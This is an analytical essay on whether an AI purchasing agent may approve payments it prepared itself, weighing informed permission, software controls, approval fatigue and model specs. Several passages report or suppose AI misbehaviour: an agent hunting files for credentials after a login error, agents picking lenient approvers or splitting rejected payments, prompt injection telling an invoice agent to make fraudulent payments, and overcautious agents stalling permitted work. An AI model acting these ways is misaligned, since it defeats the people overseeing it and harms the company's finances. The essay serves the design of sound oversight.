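1. An approver role shows that an agent may approve its own payments only if whoever granted the role meant it to cover them.
2. Companies often give agents more access than their tasks need.
3. An agent usually can't tell from its settings which grants were deliberate.
4. Therefore, the role alone does not give the agent good reason to believe that it may approve a payment it prepared.

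The evidence that companies grant too much access comes mainly from practitioners. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper with contributors from Google, IBM, Amazon and other companies, lists "over-permissioning" as a common threat but gives no figures. The term refers to giving agents broad, permanent rights "just in case". Loosely worded instructions can cause a similar problem. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them more permission than anyone intended.

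An agent that is permitted to approve its own work has a specific reason to doubt that anyone intended this. Organisations commonly separate preparing from approving, so someone who wanted to combine them would probably have said so. Permission to read invoices could also have been granted by accident, but the agent has no similar reason to doubt it, and an agent that doubted every permission would never finish its work.

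This argument covers cases A and B, where the agent's access is the only sign that it may approve its own payments. It does not apply once someone explicitly tells the agent that it may.

### Permission from someone who does not know

Suppose a manager asks the agent to clear the approval queue, which holds 40 payments. The agent prepared 14 of them, and the manager has no idea. The argument for holding back those 14 is short:

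1. Someone who waives a safeguard waives it only for the kind of situation they have in mind.
2. A person who tells an agent to approve payments may not know that it prepared some of them.
3. Therefore, the instruction does not by itself permit self-approval.

The law likewise requires human representatives to disclose a conflict before consent to it counts. Askell and Carlsmith ask a model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. A sensible agent would therefore approve the 26 payments that other people prepared and ask about the rest.

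How much the person has to know is less obvious. At a minimum, they should know that the agent prepared the payment and that nobody else will check it before the money leaves. They might also want to know about self-attribution bias, the tendency of models to judge their own actions leniently within the same conversation. A finance director who has worked with a bookkeeper for ten years knows how careful that bookkeeper is, but may never have heard of this bias.

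Permission can still be valid if the director does not know about the agent's bias. If permission required that knowledge, an agent could always find one more relevant fact the director did not know, and no permission would ever count. Whoever sets up the agent can explain the bias once, at the start.

The agent can also easily correct this ignorance by saying that it prepared 14 of the payments and asking whether it should approve those too. This argument therefore supports checking first more than refusing. If the finance director says yes, the agent has informed permission. The manager from case D still has no right to waive the rule, even after learning of the conflict.

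### Rules that protect somebody else

Some principals know all about the conflict and are still the wrong people to waive the rule:

1. Some rules that require a second approver protect customers, shareholders, lenders or auditors.
2. People can waive their own protection, but not other people's unless those people have given them that power.
3. Therefore, a principal's permission sometimes leaves the reason for a second approver in place.

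Askell and Carlsmith compare a model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. They add that a model's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. But they make this second point about people who seize or entrench power, which is far more serious than an £18,000 invoice.

The argument mostly fails in case C. Shareholders get their protection through the company's policy, which also lets the finance director waive the rule. She is using a power given to her by the people who run the company on the shareholders' behalf.

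The case for refusing is stronger when the requirement for a second approver comes from outside the company, for example from a regulator or a loan agreement. A company can also create such a requirement by what it tells outsiders. Once Bashi AI offered second-party approvals to its auditor as evidence, internal permission to skip them could not change what the auditor was relying on. An agent can act only on the obligations it knows about, though, and it may not know about a loan agreement.

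### Would the approval mislead anyone?

The argument from honesty concerns the record the agent leaves:

1. People who read an approval normally take it to mean that someone other than the preparer judged the action.
2. When an agent approves its own payment, nobody else has judged it.
3. An agent should not create false impressions, including through its actions.
4. Therefore, an agent should not record an ordinary approval of a payment it prepared.

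*"Push, PR, merge." Two minutes later* (Siacci, 2026) argues against pull requests for a developer who works alone with agents, but still describes a merge as a record that someone other than the author looked at the change.

Askell and Carlsmith rule out deceiving users through actions, technically true statements or "misleading implicature", which means suggesting something false without stating it. That rule doesn't cover an auditor who opens the file two years later, because the auditor is not a user. But Askell and Carlsmith also don't want a model to produce deceptive artifacts, and an approval record could be one.

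This argument holds even when the finance director gives permission. She knows that one agent did both jobs, so the record does not mislead her, but it can still mislead an auditor who does not know that.

A visible note solves the problem, and so does a shared understanding of what the record means. Askell and Carlsmith consider it honest to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the assumption clear. Similarly, if a company's written procedures state that approvals from the agent's account are automatic releases, and the auditor has those procedures, the record is not misleading.

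Honesty therefore requires recusal only when the agent cannot make clear to later readers who approved the action. GitHub's records at Bashi AI came close to this, since they had no place to show whether a person or a session had made the decision. A note from the agent doesn't give the payment a second check, but it keeps readers from thinking there was one.

### Five objections and their replies

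There are five main objections to having agents refuse, and some of the replies assume an honest agent. In the table below, "honest error" means the agent is trying to do its job but gets something wrong. "Bad intent" means it is pursuing an aim its principal would reject and is willing to hide this.

| Objection | Reply | Does the reply work against honest error? | Does it work against bad intent? |
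|---|---|---|---|
| Principals may organise their own work, and some have no second person | The agent should accept informed permission | Yes | No, because the agent could leave out important facts when it asks |
| An agent that vetoes valid permission takes a power nobody gave it | Recusal leaves the decision to people, who can overrule the agent | Yes | Only if someone else can approve promptly, because the agent could recuse itself to obstruct work |
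| Controls belong in software outside the model | Companies should use such software, and recusal can cover its gaps | Yes | The software can, but recusal can't |
| An agent bad enough to need the check may not honour it | A well-meaning agent can also need a check | Yes | No |
| People may drop real controls because they count on the agent's restraint | Companies should not count recusal as a control | Yes | Yes, if they keep the real controls |

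### May principals organise their own work?

Askell and Carlsmith tell models to follow an operator's unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, and to give operators less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. An instruction letting an agent release small, routine payments easily meets that standard.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes an invoice agent that proposes most payments but triggers low-value ones itself. In a sample rule, the payment system accepts the agent's request only if the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, a risk score is below 70, and the agent is acting for an accounts-payable analyst. Larger payments need further approval.

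A limit makes sense because a second approver saves more on large payments than on small ones. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 2% of payments are wrong and an approver catches 80% of those errors. If each error would lose the whole sum, a second approver saves an average of £288 on an £18,000 payment and 80p on a £50 order. Comparing those savings with the cost of an approver's time is part of a finance director's job, and an agent that refuses to act on her informed permission is replacing her judgement with its own.

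Siacci objects that a lone developer has nobody else to ask. In September 2026, Siacci and an agent were preparing to import new entries into the catalogue of an internal tool. When Siacci asked what the import would overwrite, the agent found that the import would silently replace hand-edited entries. The agent added an option that only created new entries, and wrote sixteen tests. Siacci then told the agent to push the change, open a pull request and merge it, but stopped the agent two minutes later because opening a pull request at that point would be "me approving my own review".

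Siacci was right that a pull request would have added nothing. But the agent wrote the change and a person reviewed it, so the agent was not approving its own work. An agent that refuses to approve its own work could still merge a change its principal has already examined.

The harder case is a lone developer who tells an agent to merge all the code it writes without human review. If only the developer uses the program, the developer takes the risk and may accept it. If the program holds customers' data, the customers have an interest in a second check, but the agent's refusal would not provide a second person to do it. The agent could suggest a review by another company's model, or a gradual release that the developer can undo.

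Informed permission is weak protection against a dishonest agent, because the principal may learn about the conflict only from that agent. The agent could mention that it prepared the payment but not that the supplier's bank details changed last week. The principal is safer if the payment system shows them the facts directly.

### Is recusal a veto?

The objection that refusal exceeds the agent's authority also has premises that can be examined one at a time:

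1. An agent has only the authority that its principals delegate to it.
2. Nobody has given it authority to set aside a valid permission.
3. An agent that declines to act on a valid permission sets it aside.
4. Therefore, an agent that declines exceeds its authority.

Bucci and Lu would be sympathetic to the veto objection, since they want organisations to define in advance when a delegate may decline. But they also hold that a system should deny an action unless it can establish that the action is authorised. That supports recusal in cases B and D, where the agent can't establish authorisation, so the veto objection applies mainly in case C.

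In case C, declining probably doesn't set the permission aside, because a permission gives the agent an option. A department head who has the power to sign contracts can ask a colleague to sign one without overruling whoever granted the power. But if the director *instructs* the agent to approve the payment, refusing would override her decision. Declining every time would also defeat the purpose of her permission, even if no single refusal broke an instruction.

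An agent's developer might also have given it the authority to decline. Askell and Carlsmith compare an operator to a business owner who takes on staff from an agency whose rules of conduct take precedence over the owner's. If the developer's rules include recusal, a company accepts them when it deploys the agent.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, criticises this arrangement, arguing that Anthropic's constitution answers the question of who decides with "Anthropic decides", and so relies on corporate judgement instead of public debate. The criticism concerns much more than invoices, but it applies here too. A developer that trained every copy of its model to refuse self-approval, whatever the customer wanted, would be setting part of every customer's payment policy. Allowing the agent to approve when the customer has given informed permission returns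 that decision to the customer.

Askell and Carlsmith give reasons for both sides. They want a model to avoid gaining more influence than its task needs, even when someone offers it, and an agent that declines the approving role gives up influence. But they also want a model to strongly prefer conventional, cooperative behaviour. A model that goes ahead despite some hesitation can trust that the wider system has suitable checks, and need not prevent every error itself. This reassurance is weaker for self-approval, because approving may bypass one of the checks the agent is supposed to trust.

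### Should software enforce the rule instead?

Many security specialists would prefer not to leave any of this to the agent's judgement. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of testable security requirements from an open software-security project. A pre-release version of its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, contains three requirements that matter here:

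- Application code or a policy engine must enforce access decisions, and the model must never do so. A model's statement that someone has permission cannot override the check.
- The system must block high-impact actions, such as code merges and financial transfers, until it has verified a person's approval.
- When an agent acts for someone, the system must check both the agent's own permissions and the authority that person delegated, and deny the action if either is insufficient.

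If the company had recorded who may waive the rule, the third requirement would resolve case D without asking the agent to judge the manager's message. The second requirement goes further than informed permission. If the company classed an £18,000 transfer as high-impact, the finance director could not let the agent release it alone. According to the assurance company LRQA, the released version 1.0 includes human approval for high-impact actions and authorisation checks while the agent is running.

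Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* presents a prototype built around the rule that "an agent never approves its own action". The prototype checks each action against both the task the user set and company policy. In the paper's example, a user who has permission to delete files asks an agent for this month's sales report. The prototype lets the agent read the report but would block a deletion, because the user never asked for one.

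For the purchasing agent, this protection depends on the policy check, because releasing a payment fits the task of paying suppliers and would pass the task check. The policy check would stop the payment only if somebody had written a rule against self-approval. If both checks passed, the payment would go out without a second judgement on whether the invoice was right. The prototype checks only whether the agent may act, so it doesn't replace an approver who examines the invoice.

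Taking away the agent's approver role is a simpler solution. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends reducing an agent's capability so that there is less to judge. A company that can remove the approver role from its purchasing agent should do so, since the agent can't misuse a role it doesn't have.

Recusal is still useful when software misses a conflict. A payment system that compares account names won't detect that one agent holds two accounts, but the agent may know that it prepared the payment through the other one. The agent can then decline and report the gap so somebody can fix it. This is compatible with the OWASP draft, which forbids a model from widening its own access, because recusal only narrows that access.

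### What if the agent would not honour the rule?

Recusal is a poor defence against an agent with bad intent, because an agent that set out to steal from the company would be unlikely to recuse itself when asked to approve its own actions. Protection against such an agent has to come from software limits or a separate approver.

But an agent that isn't malicious can still need a second check. In the experiments on self-attribution bias, models judged their own actions leniently with no apparent plan to cheat anyone. An agent like that might follow a rule to recuse itself even if it couldn't correct its bias. Askell and Carlsmith also hope that a model's commitment to human oversight will hold even if training fails to give it good values in other respects. An overeager agent might likewise have learned to recuse itself, though this is only a hope about what training will achieve.

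An agent with no bad intent can still do harm if an attacker manipulates it. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a case in which hidden instructions cause an invoice agent to change supplier records and start fraudulent payments. The same hidden text could include an instruction to ignore the agent's rule against approving its own actions, but a spending limit in the payment system would still apply.

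Recusal is more useful when a person has bad intent and the agent does not. A manager who invents a supplier normally needs an accomplice to approve the payment. If one agent both prepares and approves payments, the manager no longer needs an accomplice, unless the agent is honest and declines to approve. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar point about people who seized power illegitimately, who have usually needed many others to cooperate. They want a model to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse.

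The remaining worry is that a well-behaved agent makes people careless. Oracle A-Team calls the assumption that each agent will behave as expected "the weak point" in systems where agents pass work to one another. It bases this on how such systems work and does not measure how often companies drop a control because they trust an agent.

A finance director who has watched an agent decline to approve its own payments for six months may see little reason to pay for a software change that would block such approvals. If the agent's supplier then replaces the underlying model with one that approves everything, the company might not notice, because no setting in its own systems has changed. A company can guard against this by having a test agent try to approve its own dummy payment and confirming that the software blocks it.

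### Three positions compared

These arguments lead to three possible policies. An agent could always refuse to approve what it prepared, approve whenever its account allows, or refuse unless it has informed permission. The table applies each policy to the £18,000 payment.

| Case | Always recuse | Follow access | Recuse unless there is informed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: policy requires a second party, and nobody has waived it | Recuses | Approves against policy | Recuses |
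| B: policy is silent | Recuses | Approves | Recuses and asks |
| C: the finance director validly waives the rule | Recuses needlessly | Approves | Approves and leaves a note |
| D: a manager with no right to waive the rule gives permission | Recuses | Approves without authority | Recuses if it can discover that the permission is invalid |

Following the access settings makes the agent predictable and lets the company control it by changing those settings. It leads to mistakes whenever the settings don't match what the company intended. In a milder version, the agent would also obey any written policy it can read, so it would recuse itself in case A and sometimes in case D. This version would differ from the informed-permission policy mainly when the company hasn't addressed the question, as in case B.

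When an agent can't tell whether it was given both roles deliberately, asking seems better than guessing. The owner of a small firm who intended the arrangement can say so once, and that answer can cover later payments of the same kind. If the owner hadn't thought about it, they learn of the problem when the agent asks.

If an agent always recuses itself, no message can persuade it to approve its own action. Askell and Carlsmith, who generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, accept that firm rules make sense when errors are severe or when flexibility would invite manipulation. But this rule treats a £50 order like an £18,000 payment. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that uniform oversight either slows routine work or lets serious decisions through, and recommends matching the review to each action's impact and reversibility. A company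 could apply the absolute rule only to payments that it could not recover or that an outside party requires a second person to approve.

The informed-permission policy fits the arguments best, but it depends on telling case C from case D. When the agent can't look up who may waive the rule, it has to decide whether to check with someone who knows. Let *p* be the share of such permissions that are valid, *L* the average loss from going without a second approver, and *K* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

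(1 − *p*)*L* > *K*.

For the £18,000 payment, *L* is £288 and *K* is £20, so the agent should ask if more than about 7% of such permissions are invalid. For a £500 order, *L* is only £8, so asking would cost more than it saved even if every permission were invalid.

Those figures are based on honest mistakes. If a manager gave invalid permission in order to steal the £18,000, the whole sum could be lost, and asking would be worthwhile if more than one message in 900 were fraudulent. The agent would have to ask the finance director, because the manager would say yes again.

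## What harm comes from agents that doubt their authorisation?

An agent that doubts its authorisation can delay work that its principal has properly allowed. It can also ask so many questions that people stop reading them. That is worse, because recusal protects a payment only if whoever takes over the decision checks the payment.

### Work that stops when nobody is there

ConnectOnion makes software that lets one AI agent delegate tasks to others. Its *One Approval Boundary Is Enough* describes a test in which an agent received a task that explicitly called for Claude Code. The agent announced the handover, then waited five minutes without starting Claude Code. The software had already granted permission, but a second check did not recognise that permission and waited for a person to confirm. A purchasing agent that failed to recognise the finance director's waiver would stall in the same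 way.

A five-minute delay did no harm in a test, but some actions can't wait. Microsoft's *run modes*, a guide to an agent that looks after online services, gives the example of a live service that has slowed down because it is short of memory. In review mode, the agent proposes a restart, which may interrupt the service for 30 to 60 seconds, and waits for someone to click "Approve". If this happened at 3 a.m., customers might have a slow service until morning because nobody was awake to approve the restart. Companies can choose the mode separately for each trigger or scheduled task, so they can let the agent restart this service without approval and still make it ask before taking other actions.

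When an agent asks whether it is authorised, often only one person could answer. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that, for 78.9% of agents' pull requests in a collection from mid-2025, a single developer did all the reviewing, fixing and merging.

But a pending question need not stop the whole task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks some information can search for it, ask the person, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person replies. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the person can reply while the agent is busy.

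The model also shows why an agent shouldn't keep searching indefinitely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has recorded the director's waiver, and that each search finds a recorded waiver 80% of the time. The first search succeeds 40% of the time. If it fails, the waiver probably isn't on file, and a second search succeeds only 13% of the time. The purchasing agent should therefore search once or twice, then ask, and prepare the next invoice while it waits.

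### Tasks abandoned halfway

Some systems end the agent's run if nobody answers. On connic, a platform for running agents, an approval request expires after one hour unless the company sets a different limit. It then counts as rejected, which ends the run by default. Suppose the purchasing agent has prepared 25 of 40 payments when it asks about one of them at 5:30 p.m. By the next morning the request has expired, 15 suppliers have no payment prepared, and somebody has to work out where the agent stopped.

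Longer time limits, however, expose a waiting agent to software updates. Akka's *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?* points out that most organisations update their software several times in three days, and that each update would end a waiting process. Saving the agent's progress lets it resume from the same step.

Claude Code can also stop partway through a job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a session stops and asks for help after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and that the software ends the session if it is running unattended. This limit is sensible when an agent keeps trying to do something forbidden. But if the check wrongly blocked three authorised actions in a row, the rest of an unattended job would be left unfinished. An agent that recuses itself from one payment can carry on with the others only if its software allows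 it.

### Approvers who stop reading

In *Agent command execution*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, a user complains that a coding agent kept asking for permission even though the settings allowed every command. Reinstalling the program didn't help, and the user ended up going from window to window to click the approve button. The agent doubted a valid permission, and the user's approvals provided no check on its commands.

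Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence that this happens more widely. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out individual actions, but most of these were probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. To test for this, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to describe a clearly dangerous command.

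Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers might be more careful on real projects. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive, and the gap is too large for these reservations to explain easily.

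Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A survey of 203 users of coding agents suggests that careful people have the same habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. They found that 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

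Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless. The survey therefore shows how often people skip close review, but not how many bad actions they approve.

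People do reject proposals when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it put to them, compared with 3% of individual actions. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code also reported approving four of the seven types of action less casually. A request might therefore get more attention if the purchasing agent showed the old and new bank details side by side than if it only asked permission to pay £18,000.

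Asking fewer questions may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

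The second group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They saw fewer requests than the group that decided everything individually (about 11 instead of 18), but approved a larger share of the actions that went beyond the task (67% compared with 40%). The comparison is not exact, because the second group saw a request only where they had chosen to be asked. But many people evidently wanted the agent to ask and then approved actions that went beyond the task.

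Repeated approvals are also poor evidence of what a principal wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A purchasing agent that has received 50 quick approvals should not conclude that the finance director has waived the rule on self-approval.

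### Choosing a lenient approver

Some approvers review actions less closely than others, and an agent that is allowed to choose its approver can pick the one who asks the fewest questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, compared with about 2% for the type of work. Developers who gave more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review.

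An agent could exploit this without intending to deceive anyone. If one manager replies in a minute and another asks to see the contract, an agent that has learned to finish tasks quickly may keep asking the first, and the records would show a second party's approval every time.

In a related incident that Anthropic describes, an agent got a login error and began searching files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. None of these studies tested whether agents also look for the human approver most likely to say yes, but a company can prevent this by having the payment system choose the approver.

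The system should also show each approver any earlier refusals. Otherwise an agent could take a rejected £18,000 payment to another approver, or split it into two payments of £9,000. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. A finance director could then specify "not until the goods arrive" or "do not pay this supplier".

### Conflicts that outsiders invent

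If an agent stops whenever it is told it has a conflict, outsiders can stop it by inventing one. Suppose someone who wants to delay a competitor's payment poses as an auditor and emails the accounts mailbox, saying the agent has a conflict of interest and may not handle the competitor's invoices. An overcautious agent might hold the payment without telling anyone.

Ordinary tests for planted instructions could miss this. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic tried 72 such attacks ten times each on three Claude models using the automatic check, and every attempt failed. But the attacks aimed to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as stealing data or committing fraud. An attack that only made the agent stop work would not have counted as a success.

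The agent can protect itself by checking facts at their source. The payment system records who prepared a payment, so the agent doesn't need to rely on an email for that. If the email mentions a company rule the agent has never seen, the agent can ask the finance director about it and continue with the other invoices.

An attacker might also use false alarms to wear the director down. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, so an attacker could invent dozens of conflicts before sending a fraudulent invoice. Grouping similar alarms into a single question would make this harder.

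### Doubt about permissions that raise no conflict

An agent that is cautious about approving its own actions could also start to doubt ordinary permissions, such as permission to read invoices. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found in *Act or Escalate?* that some models already hand over decisions very readily. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether it would act or pass the decision to a person.

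By their estimate, GPT-5-nano would pass on half of its decisions at an accuracy of 91%, while GPT-5-mini, from the same developer, would not do so until accuracy fell to 53%. This difference shows that companies need to test each model. Newer models have replaced both and may behave differently.

Training can change the habit, and the change can carry over to new tasks. The researchers used examples from hotel bookings, loans and comment moderation to train a small model to weigh the harm of an error against the trouble of asking. The model then made the right choice every time in film recommendations, which its training had not covered. This transfer is useful when the lesson is sound, but a model trained on examples in which it always declines might also decline in unrelated work. The study did not test this.

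Anthropic measured the trade-off in its two-stage automatic check. The first stage is a quick filter with instructions to block when in doubt. By itself, it would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 harmless actions by the company's staff. Adding a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of excessive actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Those last two percentages are rough because they are based on only 52 actions.

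### When is a question worth asking?

A company can estimate whether a second opinion is worth its cost. Let *q* be the chance that an action is bad, *d* the share of bad actions that a reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from a bad action. Asking then prevents an average loss of *q·d·L*. It always costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's time and any delay. The reviewer may also wrongly reject a good action. If this happens to a share *f* of good actions, and each is worth *V*, the average cost is (1 − *q*)·*f·V*. Asking is worthwhile when

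*q·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *q*)·*f·V*.

The figures below are invented. They assume fewer bad payments and less careful reviewers than the 2% and 80% used earlier.

| | £18,000 payment | £200 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is bad (*q*) | 1% | 1% |
| Share of bad payments caught (*d*) | 60% | 60% |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | £15 | £15 |
| Share of good payments rejected (*f*) | 2% | 2% |
| Value of a good payment going ahead (*V*) | £500 | £20 |
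| **Benefit of asking** | **£108** | **£1.20** |
| **Cost of asking, including wrong rejections** | **£24.90** | **£15.40** |

The agent should ask about the large payment but not the small one. However, if waiting overnight lost a £200 discount for early payment, *c* would rise to £215, and asking about the large payment would cost more than it saved.

The reviewer's attention matters just as much. If the finance director caught only 13.6% of bad payments, like Anthropic's testers, the benefit of asking about the £18,000 would fall to about £24.50, slightly less than the cost. A director this inattentive might also reject no good payments, which would reduce the cost to £15 and make asking barely worthwhile. If the director caught only 5% of bad payments, the benefit would be £9, and asking would lose money even if no good payments were rejected.

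Asking the director about small purchases can therefore make reviews of large payments less useful. Each ten-percentage-point drop in the director's catch rate takes £18 off the value of reviewing an £18,000 payment. An agent that asks about every £200 purchase also wastes about £14 each time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a simpler rule, which assumes the reviewer is always right. Under this rule, an agent should ask whenever *qL* > *c*. For the £18,000 payment, the agent should ask if the chance of a bad payment exceeds about 0.08%. With the imperfect reviewer in the table, the threshold is about 0.23%, nearly three times as high.

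The company should supply these numbers, because an agent may estimate *q* poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the model overestimated its own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition they examined. An agent is also likely to judge a payment leniently when it has just prepared it. Past payment records would give a better estimate of the error rate, and dummy payments with planted mistakes could show how many the reviewers catch.

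The company can then build the answer into its approval settings. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how businesses can require approval only under chosen conditions. For certain outgoing payments, they can require it only when an agent starts the payment. The rule does not give the agent any authority to approve. In case A, where policy requires a second party and nobody has waived it, the agent must still recuse itself, even if the calculation favours not asking.

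### The off-switch game

The same reasoning appears in a well-known model of when a machine should let people overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure whether the action is good. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with switching off worth zero. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

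Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0]·P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0]·P(*U* < 0)}.

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting alone. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm.

The £18,000 payment has a 99% chance of gaining £500 and a 1% chance of losing £18,000, so the two terms are £495 and £180. The agent therefore gains £180 on average by letting a perfect reviewer decide. With a reviewer who catches 60% of bad payments and rejects 2% of good ones, the gain falls to about £98. Subtracting the £15 cost of asking leaves £83, which is the difference between the benefit and the cost in the table.

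Errors can make waiting worse than acting. A reviewer who rejected 3% of requests at random would prevent an average loss of £5.40 and throw away £14.85 in good payments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also work out the case in which the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

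Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions closely follow the action's value, and less attractive when the robot has good reason to be confident but the human often overrules it.

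In the off-switch game's example, an error-prone human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold.

In the model, the robot is most useful when its doubts match the evidence. Any further doubt makes it more willing to wait but also less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Training a purchasing agent to doubt all its permissions would therefore make it less useful even if its reviewers never made a mistake.

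The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an agent has a file-deletion program that is equally likely to suit an old or a new operating system. The agent knows which type of program it has, but only the human knows which system the computer runs. The wrong combination can crash the computer.

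If the agent always asks without saying which program it has, a human with the old system refuses every time, because a crash would be so harmful, and the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent asks only about the new type of program and runs the old type without asking, since the old type does little harm on the wrong system.

The agent could do even better by telling the human which program it has. Garber and colleagues show that a rational human can make every decision with no loss if the agent can pass on everything it has observed and asking is free. This is another reason for a purchasing agent to hand over its evidence along with the payment.

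## How could a rule on self-approval be written for an agent?

A company can write standing instructions that let its purchasing agent approve its own payments only with informed permission. The developer of the underlying model can also make this rule the default for every customer by including it in the document that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish such a document, and a rule on self-approval would have to be consistent with the existing text. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing these documents.

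### Claude's constitution

In the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith divide a model's principals into Anthropic, operators and users. An operator usually gives instructions in a system prompt, a standing message that the model receives before any conversation. Users are the people who then talk to the model. Operators normally get more trust than users and can't give users more trust than they have themselves.

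This limit would matter if Anthropic required a second approver for, say, very large transfers. A company that could not waive the requirement could not authorise its finance director to waive it either.

However, the limit does not separate case C from case D. The finance director and the manager may both write to the agent through the same chat window. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not their job, so both are users with equal trust. The company therefore has to state in the system prompt that only the finance director may waive the rule.

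The agent also needs a way to confirm who is writing. Askell and Carlsmith think a model should generally believe a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses, unless the context makes the claim implausible. A purchasing agent that is equally trusting would let the manager waive the rule by claiming to be the finance director.

However, they want an agent to be more cautious about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about instructions to be more careful. If recusal is the default, a message that permits self-approval deserves closer scrutiny than one that forbids it.

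Their guidance on subagents is more directly useful. A Claude model that directs subagents acts as their operator or user, and it should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions from a principal. So if a subagent replies "approved", that reply can't give the purchasing agent permission to pay.

An agent that finds it has both roles can also follow Askell and Carlsmith's advice to avoid excess power, raise concerns before a task starts and not check in needlessly. It could suggest that the company remove its approver role, which it doesn't need to prepare payments. If the company wants the agent to keep the role, the agent can ask one question at the start that covers every payment it expects to prepare.

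Askell and Carlsmith also let a model decline part of a task without giving its reasons, as long as it makes clear that it is declining. An agent that recuses itself needs to say more, because a colleague who takes over the approval needs to know that nobody has yet given the payment a second check, and the company can't fix the conflict unless it knows about it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times. It added principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and published the latest version on 29 October 2026.

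The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command with five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher-level instruction overrides a conflicting lower-level one. "Developer" here means a business that builds a product on the model, so it corresponds to Anthropic's "operator".

The model's own messages have no authority, so an agent can't give itself permission by writing "approved" earlier in the conversation. Tool results also have no authority by default. If the company keeps a list of who may waive the payment rule, the agent would read it through a tool, so the company's instructions should tell the agent to rely on that list.

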